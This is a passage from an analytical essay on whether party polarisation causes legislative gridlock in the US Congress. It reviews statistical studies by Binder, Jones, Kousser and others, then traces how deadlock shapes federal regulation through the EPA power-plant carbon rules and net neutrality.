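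Opposition that began as a tactic can become sincere in this way. The leaders may have opposed the first bill only to deny the president a success, but a few years later their voters believe the policy is wrong, and new members win office by promising to fight it. By then, a change of president may not be enough to revive the bill. The process is not inevitable, though. In Lee's data, many votes on less ideological matters did not split the parties even when the president had taken a position.

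### When united parties pass more

Political scientists once worried that American parties were too similar. In 1950 a committee of the American Political Science Association argued that voters needed distinct parties to choose between and that a cohesive party could carry out its programme even without much help from the other side. The textbook chapter *Party in Government* gives this as one of the arguments for stronger parties. It is the best reason to doubt that polarisation always causes gridlock, because a party that has the votes has less need to bargain if its own members agree.

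The Congress of 2009–10, in which Democrats briefly had the 60 votes for cloture, supports the argument. They enacted the Affordable Care Act and a huge economic stimulus, rewrote financial regulation and ended the ban on openly gay people serving in the military. Republican support for the main measures of that Congress ranged "from some to none", as Binder puts it. But even with unity and large majorities, Democrats left major proposals on education, campaign finance, global warming, immigration and guns unresolved.

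Congressional majorities rarely achieve their policy priorities without help from the minority. Lee and Curry's *Majority Party Rules?*, from the University of Maryland, identified 254 such priorities from 1985 to 2016, using leaders' opening speeches, the bill numbers reserved for leaders and press coverage. In only ten cases, or 4 per cent, did the majority get a clear success without support from members of the minority and its top leaders. The figure is low partly because government was divided for much of the period, when a party-line bill has almost no chance of becoming law, so it is weaker evidence of what a party can do when it holds both chambers and the presidency. Over the period as a whole, though, a majority usually needed the minority's help, so its chances of success depended heavily on whether the minority chose to cooperate.

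Strong party leaders could make cooperation easier because they deal with almost everything and can trade a concession on one bill for a gain on another, whereas a committee can bargain only over its own subject. Barber and McCarty accept that this is possible but note that leaders can make such deals only if their members see a political advantage in them. Deals are hard to reach when either side thinks it will be better off if the talks fail.

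### Telling strategy from conviction

Voting records don't show members' motives, so the best evidence of strategic opposition comes from cases where the political situation changes but the policy doesn't. The debt limit, the legal cap on federal borrowing, is close to such a case, and Lee devotes a chapter of *Insecure Majorities* to it. Barack Obama voted against raising the limit as a senator in 2006, when George W. Bush was president, but asked Congress to raise it when he was president himself. The amounts and circumstances differed, but his change of office is the more obvious explanation for the reversal.

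Another possible sign of strategic opposition is lawmakers turning against their own proposals. In January 2010 the Senate voted on a bill to create a commission that would propose ways to reduce the federal deficit. Obama had endorsed it a few days earlier. It received 53 of the 60 votes it needed, and several Republicans who had sponsored the idea voted against it. Their reversal looks strategic, but some opponents said they feared the commission would recommend higher taxes, and a senator might reasonably worry more about that after a Democratic president has embraced the plan. In 2024, Republican senators rejected a border bill that one of their colleagues had negotiated, after Trump came out against it. They could also give a policy reason, that the final text was too weak.

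Opponents' demands during negotiations can help separate the two explanations. A lawmaker who objects to a bill's content should be able to name changes that would win his vote, and should vote for the bill if he gets them. If he gets the changes and then asks for more, or says that the bill should wait until after the election, he probably has another reason for opposing it. Another test is to compare retiring lawmakers with otherwise similar colleagues who are running again. Retiring lawmakers no longer have to fear a primary, so if they support a bill much more often, electoral pressure is probably keeping some of those colleagues from supporting it.

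Comparing state legislatures would help with the larger dispute over Lee's thesis. If close competition causes strategic opposition, the minority should cooperate less in states where it might soon win control than in states where it has no chance, even if the parties are equally far apart on policy. Agenda control can be tested when a blocked bill gets a vote. If 218 members force the bill to the floor and it passes although most of the majority party opposes it, the leaders' decision not to hold a vote had been stopping it in the House.

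## What the statistical studies found

To learn how often political division stops bills, political scientists have compared Congresses, and later individual bills, over several decades. They first studied divided government because it had become common. According to Binder, government was divided 14 per cent of the time between 1897 and 1954, but two-thirds of the time between 1955 and 1990.

### Counting landmark laws

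In *Divided We Govern* (1991), the political scientist David Mayhew asked whether Congress passes fewer important laws when government is divided. He compiled a list of important laws by combining the judgements of journalists at the time with those of policy specialists looking back. Between 1946 and 1990, unified governments did not pass significantly more of these laws than divided ones. The public mood, the president's electoral cycle and coalitions that cut across left and right seemed to matter more.

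Mayhew's result does little to settle whether polarisation causes policy stagnation, because the parties overlapped ideologically for much of that period. A president could find allies in a Congress run by the other party, so divided control may have been a smaller obstacle than it is now.

Other researchers chose different laws and got different answers, as Jones recounts. Sean Kelly applied different criteria for importance to Mayhew's data and found that divided government did reduce the number of important laws. Charles Cameron and colleagues found that it reduced landmark laws but increased less significant ones. George Edwards and colleagues studied failed bills and found that divided government stopped more of the bills the president opposed, but no more of those he supported.

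Counting laws has become harder since the late 1980s, when Congress began to combine more measures into huge bills, so one law may now cover what several once did. A count also leaves out the demand for laws, which Mayhew doubted that anyone could define and measure. But when he later tracked presidents' main proposals over sixty years, he found that unified control improved their chances.

### Failed issues as a share of the agenda

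Binder measured deadlock as the percentage of salient issues on which Congress and the president had not acted. She listed every legislative issue discussed in the unsigned editorials of the *New York Times* and counted an issue as salient if the newspaper published at least four editorials on it during one Congress. She then used news coverage and congressional documents to check whether Congress and the president had acted on it.

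The score rose overall between 1947 and 2012. It was lowest in the mid-1960s, under Lyndon Johnson, and reached 71 per cent in 2011–12, the same as in 1999–2000. The busy Congress of 2009–10 scored nearly 30 points lower than the Congress of 2011–12.

One newspaper's editorial board decides what counts as a problem in this measure. If its editorials call for stricter gun laws and Congress passes none, that counts as a failure, though opponents of gun control would call it a success. An unresolved issue can also return to the editorial page in the next Congress and count as a failure again. Binder thinks this may be one reason the number of salient issues jumped in several Congresses after 2000. She looked for signs that the *Times* had started publishing more editorials or that her new database had inflated the count, and found none.

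Other choices make Congress look more productive than it was. Binder counted the debt-limit deal of 2011 as a success, though it left more than a trillion dollars of savings to a special committee that then failed to agree on them. She believes her figure of 71 per cent understates the deadlock in that Congress.

To explain these changes, Binder fitted a statistical model to all 33 Congresses. Her measure of polarisation combined the share of moderates in each chamber with the distance between the party medians. She measured disagreement between the chambers by the difference between the percentages of the House and Senate that voted for conference reports, the final texts that negotiators from both chambers send back for approval. The average difference ranged from 2 percentage points in 1955–56 to 11 in 1993–94.

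Binder found that deadlock increased with polarisation and with disagreement between the chambers. The link with disagreement between the chambers held even when she left out 2011–12, when different parties controlled the House and the Senate. Her measure probably understates recent disagreement because it relies on conference reports, which Congress now seldom uses. There were about a hundred per Congress before 2001 but seven in 2011–12.

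Divided government was also associated with more deadlock, but the estimate fell short of statistical significance (p = .07 in a one-tailed test). If divided government made no difference, chance alone would produce an estimate at least this large about 7 times in 100, and researchers usually want fewer than 5. The effect becomes significant if the Congress of 2003–04 is excluded. That Congress left 60 per cent of salient issues unresolved under unified Republican control, compared with an average of 40 per cent under unified government. Because the result depends on a single Congress, it is weak evidence either way.

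Binder also tested whether recent Congresses differed from earlier ones. She fitted the model to the years up to 2000 and used it to predict the next six Congresses. The average error was only about one failed issue per Congress, although the model underestimated deadlock in 2011–12 and overestimated it in the Congress that responded to the attacks of 11 September. Most of the recent deadlock therefore seems to continue the older pattern.

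Her series ends in 2012. *Agent-Enhanced Large Language Models for Researching Political Institutions* (Loffredo and Yun, 2025) applied a similar method to 2013–24, using a language model that could search databases of news articles and bills. The model identified ten issues for 2019–20. Congress passed no related law on four of them, which gives a deadlock score of 40 per cent.

That score does not show that Congress recovered after 2012. The categories were broad, such as "healthcare policy", and a single related law counted as success. One of the four failures was the impeachment of the president, which is not a problem a new law could solve. The other three were climate change, gun control, and police reform and racial justice. Loffredo and Yun present their scores as a demonstration of the tool, not a replication of Binder's work.

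### Measuring division bill by bill

Binder's scores describe whole Congresses, so they cannot show whether the issues that failed were the ones that divided the parties. Jones tested the claim more directly by looking at individual proposals. He took 230 major proposals from lists that the magazine *Congressional Quarterly Weekly Report* published between 1975, when the Senate adopted its present threshold for cloture, and 1998. Of these, 181 became law and 49 failed.

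For each proposal, Jones measured the party gap, the difference between the percentage of Democrats and the percentage of Republicans who voted yea on the last recorded vote. The average gap in the Senate was 29 percentage points, but the gap varied widely between proposals within a single Congress. In 1997–98, for instance, the parties were far apart on managed health care and much closer on transport funding.

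When Jones considered divided government alone, it raised the chance of failure by 12 percentage points. Once he took account of the party gap and the seats held by the president's party, divided government no longer had a significant effect. Nor did he find one when he tested whether it mattered more for bills with a wide party gap. His simplest equation uses only Senate figures:

log-odds of failure = −3.0646 + 0.1449P − 0.0020PS

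P is the party gap in points, and S is the percentage of Senate seats held by the president's party. Log-odds are the natural logarithm of the ratio of the chance of failure to the chance of passage. They are zero when the two are equally likely and positive when failure is more likely. Because of the last term, a wide gap raises the log-odds of failure less when the president's party has more seats.

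If the president's party has 41 per cent of the seats, each point of the gap adds 0.1449 − 0.0020 × 41 = 0.0629 to the log-odds of failure. Failure becomes more likely than passage when the gap exceeds 3.0646 ÷ 0.0629, or about 48.7 points. With 51 per cent of the seats, the threshold rises to about 71 points. With 61 per cent, it would be above 100 points, the largest possible gap, so passage is always more likely.

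The equation gives these chances of failure:

| Party gap in the Senate | President's party has 41% of seats | 44% | 51% | 61% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 points | 4% | 4% | 4% | 4% |
| 30 points | 24% | 20% | 14% | 8% |
| 60 points | 67% | 59% | 38% | 16% |
| 90 points | 93% | 89% | 69% | 27% |

Division matters a great deal in these figures, but it does not make failure certain. If the president's party has 51 per cent of the seats, a bill with a gap of 60 points still has a better than even chance of passing. Jones's equation still gets 33 of the 230 proposals wrong, about a third fewer than the 49 errors that would result from guessing that every proposal would pass.

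In January 2027 Trump's party will have 44 per cent of the Senate seats, which puts the threshold at about 54 points. If every Democrat and 20 of the 44 Republicans voted for a bill, the gap would be roughly that size.

The equation averages over bills from an earlier period and takes no account of whether a particular bill has the votes it needs, so its result is not a forecast for the new Congress. For example, if only eleven Republicans joined all the Democrats, the gap would be 75 points and the equation would give a 77 per cent chance of failure, even though those eleven votes would be enough to override a veto in the Senate.

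Jones also left out about a third of the proposals on the magazine's lists because they had no recorded vote in one or both chambers. His data therefore omit bills that leaders kept off the floor to avoid splitting their party. This helps explain why only 21 per cent of his proposals failed, a much lower rate than in most of Binder's Congresses. Jones made rough estimates of the party gap for most of the missing proposals and found that including them would not have changed his main results significantly, but such estimates are uncertain for bills that never came to a vote.

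The timing of the measurement is a bigger problem for a forecast. The gap is measured at the last vote, after negotiators have changed the bill. If the sponsors of a divisive bill drop the parts that the other party dislikes, it may pass with a small gap and be recorded as one the parties agreed on. A small gap can therefore result from successful bargaining as well as help a bill pass. And while a bill is still in committee, when a forecast would be most useful, nobody knows what the final gap will be.

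### Divided government in California

California provides a test under simpler rules, since most bills there need only a simple majority in the legislature. Its parties also grew closer before they moved apart. In 1914 the state began letting candidates run for both parties' nominations, a practice known as cross-filing. Popular incumbents often won both, and polarisation in the legislature fell until the 1950s. It began to rise after the state restricted cross-filing in 1954 and abolished it in 1959.

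In *Does Partisan Polarization Lead to Policy Gridlock in California?*, Kousser (2010) used this history to separate the effect of polarisation from the effects of trends that only went up. He and his assistants identified the state's major issues from the *Los Angeles Times* in the first year of each governor's term between 1931 and 2004, and checked how many led to a law. On average, 53.3 per cent of these issues went unresolved under divided government and 29.6 per cent under unified government.

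Polarisation had no measurable effect of its own, but it magnified the effect of divided government. When polarisation was near zero on Kousser's scale, as in the 1930s, moving from unified to divided government added about 12 points to gridlock. At 0.3, the level of the 1980s and 1990s, the same change added about 34 points.

Kousser concludes that disagreement between the branches is the main constraint, not polarisation between the parties. But his coefficients also suggest that polarisation worsens gridlock under divided government, where raising it from 0 to 0.3 increases predicted gridlock from about 43 to 58 per cent. Under unified government, the same increase lowers predicted gridlock from about 30 to 24 per cent, though that drop is well within the margin of error. Polarisation seems to have no effect on average because the two cases partly offset each other.

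These estimates come from small samples. Kousser compared only 20 years, and no agenda contained more than ten issues. The 1991 agenda had just three, and the state resolved one of them. One more law would have cut gridlock that year from 67 to 33 per cent.

*The Institutional Consequences of Congressional Polarization*, a doctoral dissertation on significant bills in Congress from 1947 to 2006, found a similar pattern. As polarisation rose, gridlock tended to fall under unified government, but fewer bills became law under divided government. Under divided government, bills on which the president took a position were less likely to pass, while those on which he took none were more likely to.

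Jones found no separate effect of divided government, so the studies disagree about the mechanism. The studies may be partly measuring the same thing, because a president whose party holds only 41 per cent of Senate seats always faces divided government. In either account, polarisation causes the least stagnation when one party can pass its bills without the other.

### What still passes

Curry and Lee's *Non-Party Government* examined recorded votes on bills that became law between 1973 and 2016. Recent laws had nearly as much support from both parties as those of the 1970s, and most landmark laws on Mayhew's list also had substantial support from both. This suggests that united majorities do not now govern alone, since recent laws would then have less support from the minority party than older ones. For the main set of laws, the study used each chamber's first vote on passage. Later votes,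 on the compromise between the chambers, usually attract broader support, so using first votes made partisanship easier to find.

However, a study of laws leaves out the bills that died. If the voting rules let through only bills that both parties support, the laws will look bipartisan no matter how many other bills fail. Laws can therefore stay as bipartisan as before while deadlock grows.

Curry and Lee's list of 254 majority-party priorities avoids this problem because it includes failures. They recorded whether the majority got most of what it wanted, some of it or nothing. Majorities in recent Congresses were more united than those of the 1980s and 1990s but failed somewhat more often, whereas advocates of stronger parties in 1950 had hoped that unity would bring more success. The minority has also become more united, and it can use the same rules to block the majority.

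The change is still smaller than talk of a paralysed Congress suggests. In *The Limits of Party*, Curry and Lee (2020) argue that lawmaking has been largely continuous. In a comment for the publisher, Mayhew wrote that lawmaking had changed in recent decades "[n]ot as much as we might think!"

*Measuring the stasis* (2024), by Clare Brock and Daniel Mallinson, examined the size of changes as well as their number in federal budgets and public laws from 1948 to 2020. It compared polarisation with kurtosis, a statistic that is high when most changes are tiny, a few are enormous and not many fall in between. As polarisation grew, Congress passed fewer laws, but the changes it did make were larger, according to Penn State's *Political polarization may slow legislation, make higher-stakes laws likelier*. Brock said that "gridlock" did not accurately describe this behaviour, which she saw as long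 inaction broken by moments of great volatility.

This resembles the earlier example of a growing danger, in which deadlock could give way to a large change. But the finding is a correlation, and the data contain less information than they seem to. Brock and Mallinson calculated kurtosis over five-year windows, each starting a year after the last, so neighbouring windows share four of their five years. The 73 years of data provide only about 14 windows that do not overlap.

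Some of the pattern may also come from how Congress groups policies into bills. If leaders combine ten small bills into one, the number of laws falls and the average law gets bigger, even if policy changes no more than before. *The decline of incrementalism in U.S. lawmaking* (Lewallen, 2024) points to institutional changes in the 1990s that made it easier for majority leaders to enact their agenda and made specialised policy work more partisan. Those changes could have produced both larger laws and more party conflict.

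Demand for new policy may itself come in bursts. *Punctuated equilibrium or incrementalism in policymaking* (2019) shows that a pattern of tiny and huge changes is evidence of friction in the political system only under certain assumptions about the events and public demands the system responds to. A financial crash or a pandemic can cause a jump in spending even when the parties agree and nothing blocks new policy. To attribute the jumps to polarisation, researchers would also need to measure the events and demands that preceded them.

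### Gridlock as a cause of polarisation

Deadlock might also help extreme candidates win. Marc Jacob, Barton Lee and Gabriele Gratton illustrate this with a moderate Democratic voter who wants to raise the federal minimum wage from $7.25 an hour to $10. The Democratic candidate wants $35, while the Republican wants to keep $7.25. On this issue the voter prefers the Republican, because $7.25 is much closer to $10 than $35 is. But if she thinks Congress will never pass the $35 wage, she can vote for her own party without much risk.

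A short calculation shows how this works. The $35 wage is $25 away from what she wants, and the existing wage is $2.75 away, so enacting the candidate's plan would cost her an extra $22.25. Suppose that she values having her own party in office as much as a $5 improvement in the wage. If p is the chance that the plan becomes law, she votes for the Democrat when

22.25 × p < 5

She will therefore support the extreme candidate if the chance is below about 22 per cent. The more deadlock she expects, the more extreme a candidate she can accept.

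Jacob and colleagues tested the idea on almost 9,000 Americans of voting age. They told only a randomly chosen half about the high level of gridlock. Everyone then said how likely they thought policy change was and chose between candidates in hypothetical elections. The information made people more doubtful that policy would change. It also made moderates more willing to support an extreme candidate from their own party, though they still preferred moderate candidates.

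Random assignment makes it clear that the information caused the difference. It is less certain how far the result applies to real elections, where voters hear about gridlock from many sources and may not think about a bill's chances at all. The experiment also cannot show how much of the rise in polarisation since the 1970s came from this effect. Still, the result suggests a plausible reason why polarisation and deadlock might rise together even if polarisation were not the only cause, since each could make the other worse.

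### What can be said about cause

Comparisons between Congresses provide few observations because a new Congress begins only every two years. Binder's 66 years of data cover only 33 Congresses, too few to reliably separate the effect of polarisation from that of other trends, such as closer competition for control and more frequent demands for 60 votes in the Senate. Binder tested whether deadlock carried over from one Congress to the next and found no sign that it did, but this does not rule out another cause that rose at the same time as polarisation.

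Jones's data are less vulnerable to this problem because he could compare bills within the same Congress. In one version of his analysis, he added a separate term for each Congress to account for everything its bills had in common, such as the president, the economy and the closeness of the next election. The estimates for the party gap hardly changed, so a trend shared by all bills is unlikely to explain them.

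That comparison also reduces the worry about reverse causation, in which gridlock leads voters to choose more extreme lawmakers. This would change who sits in the next Congress, but it cannot explain why, among bills considered by the same lawmakers, the divisive ones failed more often. The bills may differ in other ways, however. An expensive or badly designed proposal might divide the parties but fail for reasons unrelated to that division.

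California's cross-filing rules come closer to an experiment, because a change in election law appears to have affected polarisation. The evidence would be strong if the change had affected gridlock only through polarisation. But candidates who needed votes from both parties may also have pursued different issues, and 20 observations are too few to check this.

The studies also select their material differently. Binder relies on the issues that one newspaper treated as important, Jones on proposals that reached a vote, and Curry and Lee partly on bills that became law. Since these choices have different biases, it is reassuring that none of the results contradicts the view that division makes failure more likely. The evidence is good enough to believe that division contributes to deadlock, especially when neither party can pass laws alone, but too thin to say how much of the deadlock would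 disappear if the parties moved closer together.

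## What happens to regulation when Congress is deadlocked

Those studies counted laws and bills, but federal agencies also make policy, and they usually have a law to act under. *How many major US laws delegate to federal agencies?* (McCann and Shipan, 2022) found that more than 99 per cent of major federal laws from 1947 to 2016 gave agencies some power to make policy. A deadlocked Congress cannot easily take that power back, so regulation can change while the law behind it stays the same.

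Old laws often fit new problems badly. *Old Statutes, New Problems* (Freeman and Spence, 2014) describes how the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) applied the Clean Air Act of 1970 to climate change. The Act requires permits for sources that emit more than 100 or 250 tons of a pollutant a year. Far more buildings emit that much carbon dioxide than that much soot, so the EPA raised the threshold for greenhouse gases. In 2014 the Supreme Court ruled that the agency could not change numbers that Congress had written into the law. Freeman and Spence think agencies usually act strategically in such cases, and sometimes narrow their own jurisdiction to avoid losing in court.

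### How party division reaches the agencies

When Congress passes fewer laws, agencies receive fewer new powers. Divided government may also change how Congress distributes those powers. In *Divided Government and the Fragmentation of American Law*, Farhang and Yaver (2016) argue that lawmakers fighting the president for control of the bureaucracy split a law's implementation among several bodies to keep more influence over it.

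The Senate has to confirm the people who run agencies, and confirmation delays have grown along with polarisation. An acting head can run an ordinary department for a while, but a commission decides by vote, so empty seats can stall it. The Federal Communications Commission (FCC) has five seats, of which one party can hold no more than three. It was split two to two from January 2021 until September 2023 because the Senate did not confirm a fifth member. The National Labor Relations Board, which rules on disputes between employers and unions, had only two of its five members for 27 months from 2008. The Supreme Court decided in 2010 that two members were too few to act for the board, which put almost 600 of the board's decisions in doubt.

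Presidents respond to deadlock by looking for powers in old statutes. Since May 2025, Trump's Department of Energy has issued more than 40 orders and extensions to delay the closure of power plants, using an emergency power that Congress created in 1935. The D.C. Circuit, the federal appeals court in Washington, struck down the order for a Michigan coal plant. It held that the power covers immediate emergencies, not long-term planning, according to Benesch's *D.C. Circuit Rejects DOE's Use Of Emergency Authority* (2026). Presidents can also issue executive orders, including on AI, but the next president can revoke them.

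Some scholars think deadlock makes agencies stronger. Boushey and McGrath (2015), who compiled more than 150,000 rules proposed or adopted by state agencies, argue that officials exploit disagreement among the politicians who oversee them. McGinnis and Rappaport (2023) object that such rulemaking is itself a cause of polarisation. A law usually needs a compromise between factions, but a president's appointees can write a rule that suits the middle of the president's party.

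In the earlier example of a polarised legislature, no bill could replace a policy between 35 and 72. Suppose an old statute lets an agency set policy anywhere between 40 and 70. A president who favours regulation chooses 40, and a successor who opposes it chooses 70. Congress can replace neither policy, so regulation moves 30 points each time one kind of president replaces the other, although the statute never changes.

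The dispute over whether agencies should use old laws in this way is also about democracy. The legal scholars Jonathan Adler and Christopher Walker worry that agencies use statutes for purposes the lawmakers who passed them never imagined. *Institutional Gridlock* (2020), an essay in The Regulatory Review, responds that using old statutes this way lets policy follow the preferences of people alive now. That argument is stronger when a majority supports the agency's policy, which a president's election doesn't guarantee on any single issue.

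### One rule from proposal to repeal

EPA proposed carbon standards for power plants in May 2023, extended the public comment period in June, asked for further comments in November and issued the final rule on 25 April 2024, according to its *Greenhouse Gas Standards and Guidelines for Fossil Fuel-Fired Power Plants* (2026). Coal plants due to stay open longest would have had to meet a limit based on capturing 90 per cent of their carbon dioxide by January 2032. Those closing somewhat earlier would have had to meet a limit based on burning 40 per cent natural gas by January 2030.

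Opponents sued, but in October 2024 the Supreme Court declined to suspend the rule while the case went on. Three weeks later Trump won the presidential election. On 8 January 2025, twelve days before he took office, the outgoing administration rejected requests to reconsider the standards, declaring in a notice that they "remain in place and undisturbed" (Federal Register, 2025).

That lasted until March, when the new administration announced that it would reconsider them. In June EPA (2025) proposed to repeal all greenhouse gas standards for power plants, with a narrower repeal as an alternative, and gave the public 45 days to comment. The final version went to the White House for review in May 2026 (Chemnick, 2026). The agency's head, Lee Zeldin, signed the narrower repeal on 14 September, and it was due to take effect on 16 November.

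Environmental groups challenged EPA's repeal of the emissions rule within hours of its publication. Twenty-one states also sued on 1 October, arguing that EPA had ignored reasonable alternatives and the health and climate costs, according to Boston 25 News' *States and cities sue over Trump's EPA eliminating rule that limits emissions*.

The repeal took 15 months from proposal to signature, four months longer than the rule had taken. Repeals are slow because they have to go through the same procedure as new rules.

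### Faster ways to undo a rule

The Congressional Review Act of 1996 lets Congress cancel a recent rule by passing a resolution with a simple majority in each chamber. Senators cannot filibuster the resolution, but the president can veto it. If it becomes law, the agency may not issue a rule that is "substantially the same" unless Congress passes a new law allowing it.

A president will seldom agree to cancel a rule made by his own agencies, so the Act matters mostly just after a change of party. If an agency finishes a rule in roughly the last 60 working days of a congressional session, the next Congress gets a new chance to cancel it. Congress had cancelled only one rule under the Act before 2017. That year, Republicans cancelled more than a dozen Obama-era rules. Democrats cancelled three rules in 2021. One was a Trump rule that had loosened limits on methane, so the Act can restore regulation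 as well as remove it, but Congress cannot use it to write new rules.

Agencies therefore hurry to finish important rules by the spring of an election year. The power-plant standards of April 2024 were finished early enough to avoid repeal under the Act, so Trump's EPA needed a full rulemaking to undo them. The Act's reach is disputed. In 2025 Republicans used it to cancel waivers that let California set vehicle standards stricter than federal ones, although the Senate's adviser on procedure had concluded that waivers were not rules. The administration was still fighting over such waivers in the D.C. Circuit in October 2026 (Goldberg, 2026, *Courts Can't Nix Calif. Waiver Moves, EPA Tells DC Circ*).

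Courts can undo rules of any age. Under the major questions doctrine, an agency needs clear permission from Congress before it decides a matter of great economic or political importance. Postell's *Does the Major Questions Doctrine Get Congress Right?* traces the doctrine through a series of cases to *West Virginia v. EPA* (2022), in which the Supreme Court first adopted the name. The doctrine is hardest on rules that apply an old statute to a new problem, because lawmakers could hardly have given clear permission for something they had not thought of. An agency that loses in court can ask Congress for that permission, but if Congress is deadlocked, the status quo usually stays.

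The other change is in how courts treat ordinary ambiguity in a law. From 1984 courts followed the Chevron doctrine, which required judges to accept an agency's reading of an unclear law if it was reasonable, so two administrations could read the same words differently and both win in court. The Supreme Court ended this in June 2024 in *Loper Bright Enterprises v. Raimondo*, and judges now decide the best reading themselves. *The Existential Challenge to the Administrative State* (Emerson, 2025) describes both decisions as part of a wider campaign by the Court to narrow what agencies may do.

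An opponent of a rule now only has to persuade judges that another reading of the statute is better. But the end of Chevron could also stop policy from going back and forth, because a court's reading binds the next administration too. National Law Review's *EPA Partially Repeals Power Plant Carbon Rules* (2026) suggests that this affected EPA's choice of the narrower repeal. The agency based that repeal mainly on technical findings, such as the cost of capturing carbon, on which courts still give agencies some latitude. If it had relied on its reading of the Act and lost, the court's reading could have bound it permanently.

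### Power-plant carbon rules since 2015

The 2024 standards were the third federal attempt to regulate carbon dioxide from existing power plants since a climate bill failed in the Senate in 2010. The first, Obama's Clean Power Plan, relied largely on shifting electricity generation from coal to cleaner sources. The second, Trump's Affordable Clean Energy rule, was based only on modest efficiency improvements at each coal plant.

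| Date | Event | Federal carbon limits on existing plants |
|---|---|---|
| August 2015 | Obama's EPA issues the Clean Power Plan | Due to begin in 2022 |
| February 2016 | The Supreme Court suspends the plan | None |
| June 2019 | Trump's EPA repeals the plan and issues the Affordable Clean Energy rule | None until states write their plans |
| January 2021 | The D.C. Circuit strikes down the 2019 rule | None |
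| June 2022 | The Supreme Court rejects the Clean Power Plan's approach in *West Virginia v. EPA* | None; the 2019 rule revives in October, but EPA postpones its deadline |
| April 2024 | Biden's EPA issues the Carbon Pollution Standards | Due to begin in 2030 |
| September 2026 | Trump's EPA repeals most of the standards | None once the repeal takes effect |

In eleven years, rules from three presidents never forced any existing plant to cut its emissions. New plants, however, are still subject to standards from 2015, and new gas turbines must also meet efficiency requirements from 2024.

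EPA has also proposed to repeal those remaining standards and to find that the Clean Air Act gives it no authority over greenhouse gases from power plants. EPA (2026) estimates that the September repeal will save up to $310 billion, but that this further step would save only $370 million in compliance costs over 20 years. Its main effect would be on future rules. If EPA completes the repeal in 2027, as expected, and the courts accept its reading of the Act, a later president could not restore the limits without a new law, and policy reversals would give way to stagnation.

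### Net neutrality

Net neutrality is the principle that internet providers should treat all traffic alike, without blocking or slowing some websites or charging for faster delivery. The main statute, from 1934, lets the FCC regulate telephone companies as "common carriers", which must serve everyone on fair terms. The dispute has been over whether broadband counts as the same kind of service.

The FCC first tried to impose net neutrality without classifying broadband as a common carrier. The D.C. Circuit rejected most of that attempt in January 2014. Freeman and Spence cite the case as another example of an outdated law. In 2015 the commission's three Democrats reclassified broadband over the votes of its two Republicans, and a court applied Chevron and upheld the new rules. A Republican majority repealed the rules in December 2017, again by three votes to two, and a court also upheld most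 of that decision. The Senate voted 52 to 47 in 2018 to cancel the repeal under the Congressional Review Act, but House leaders did not hold a vote.

Biden's FCC could not act while it was split two to two. It restored the rules in April 2024, again by three to two, but a federal appeals court suspended them before they took effect. In January 2025 the court struck them down, citing *Loper Bright*, and held that broadband was not a common-carrier service under the statute. A future Democratic majority on the commission will therefore find it much harder to adopt such rules, as its predecessors did in 2015.

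California passed its own net neutrality law in 2018 and has enforced it since 2021. *Administrative States*, an article in the *Texas Law Review*, argues that states can succeed where federal agencies fail, and that Obama's initiatives survive almost entirely at the state level. State regulation protects people only in states that choose to act, and only as long as Congress doesn't override it.

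### When reversal amounts to stagnation

Net neutrality policy did change, as the 2015 rules applied for three years. Providers could comply immediately because the rules mostly prohibited certain practices. The power-plant rules required equipment that takes years to build, so none lasted until its deadline. Whether a reversal amounts to stagnation seems to depend largely on whether the rule takes effect before the next government can remove it.

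Firms that expect a reversal have reason to wait. Suppose the owner of a coal plant can spend $100 million on carbon capture now, which would be wasted if the rule falls, or start later and pay an extra $40 million for rushed work if the rule survives. If p is the chance that it survives, starting now pays when

40 × p > 100 × (1 − p)

The owner invests now only if the rule has more than about a 71 per cent chance of surviving. If it must survive two presidential elections at even odds each time, the chance is 25 per cent, and the owner waits. If most owners wait, there is little demand for pipelines and storage sites. One reason EPA gave for the 2026 repeal was that this infrastructure was unlikely to be ready by 2032. Cost and engineering may explain most of the delay, but owners who expect a repeal can also make one more likely by putting off investment.

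Freeman and Spence predicted in 2014 that rules that survived the courts might last, because they are hard to reverse once firms have begun to adapt. EPA's limits on mercury from power plants fit this prediction. By the time the Supreme Court ruled against the limits in 2015, most plants had already installed the controls, but the carbon rules never reached that stage.

For the public, the result was the same as if EPA had never regulated existing plants. Emissions fell anyway, mainly because gas and renewable energy displaced coal. By 2019 the power sector emitted about a third less carbon dioxide than in 2005, roughly the cut that the Clean Power Plan had sought by 2030. For firms, constant reversal can be worse than a stable lack of rules, because a plant may run for 40 years and its owner has had to plan for several incompatible sets of rules. EPA promises that its broader repeal would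 give businesses certainty, but for now National Law Review's *EPA Repeals Power Plant Carbon Pollution Standards* (2026) warns owners of longer-term uncertainty about all the remaining standards.

### Drift, and who gains from deadlock

The political scientist Jacob Hacker brought the idea of drift into the study of American social policy in a 2004 article, *Privatizing Risk without Privatizing the Welfare State*. He argued that welfare programmes protected people less than before, because jobs and families had changed and the laws had not kept up. He was answering scholars who took the survival of its main laws as evidence that the welfare state had withstood conservative attacks. In Hacker's account, opponents could weaken a programme by blocking updates to it, without winning a vote to repeal it.

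The federal petrol tax is a simple example. Congress last raised it in 1993, to 18.4 cents a gallon. Prices have more than doubled since then, so the tax on each gallon now buys less than half of what it did, and newer cars use fewer gallons to cover the same distance.

Hacker distinguished drift from conversion, in which officials use an existing law for new purposes. Drift is more likely when a law is hard to amend and gives officials little discretion, and conversion becomes more likely as their discretion grows. The EPA attempted conversion when it used the Clean Air Act against climate change. The major questions doctrine and *Loper Bright* narrow agencies' discretion, which makes drift more likely on issues where Congress is deadlocked.

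Scholars disagree about whether this favours one side. Hacker and Paul Pierson argued in *Winner-Take-All Politics* (2010) that it favours the rich and those who want less government, because the economy creates new risks and inequalities that only new laws can address. Lee found that polarisation has not systematically helped either side. Social Security pensions support her view. Congress linked them to prices in the 1970s, so they rise automatically unless lawmakers agree to stop them, and deadlock protects the programme from cuts.

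Courts may also bias policy against regulation. *Administrative States* predicts that judges will accept presidential control of agencies but reject decisions that extend regulation. The defeats of the Clean Power Plan and net neutrality fit that prediction, but the ruling against Trump's emergency orders for coal plants does not. In the numerical example, suppose a court rules that the statute allows nothing stricter than 60. Policy then swings only between 60 and 70. It is more stable, but the side that wants strict rules has lost 20 points while the other side has lost nothing. If the court had instead ruled out anything looser than 50, the other side would have borne the loss.

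Deadlock favours opponents of regulation when a danger is new or growing and no law covers it. It favours supporters when a strong law already exists and adjusts without new legislation.

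## Climate, guns and immigration: three issues that stalled

In 2009–10, Democrats left global warming, guns and immigration unresolved, among other issues. On each of the three, a proposal has at some point won a majority in one chamber of Congress but failed to become law. Party division contributed to all three failures, but through different rules, and each failure also had other causes.

### Climate

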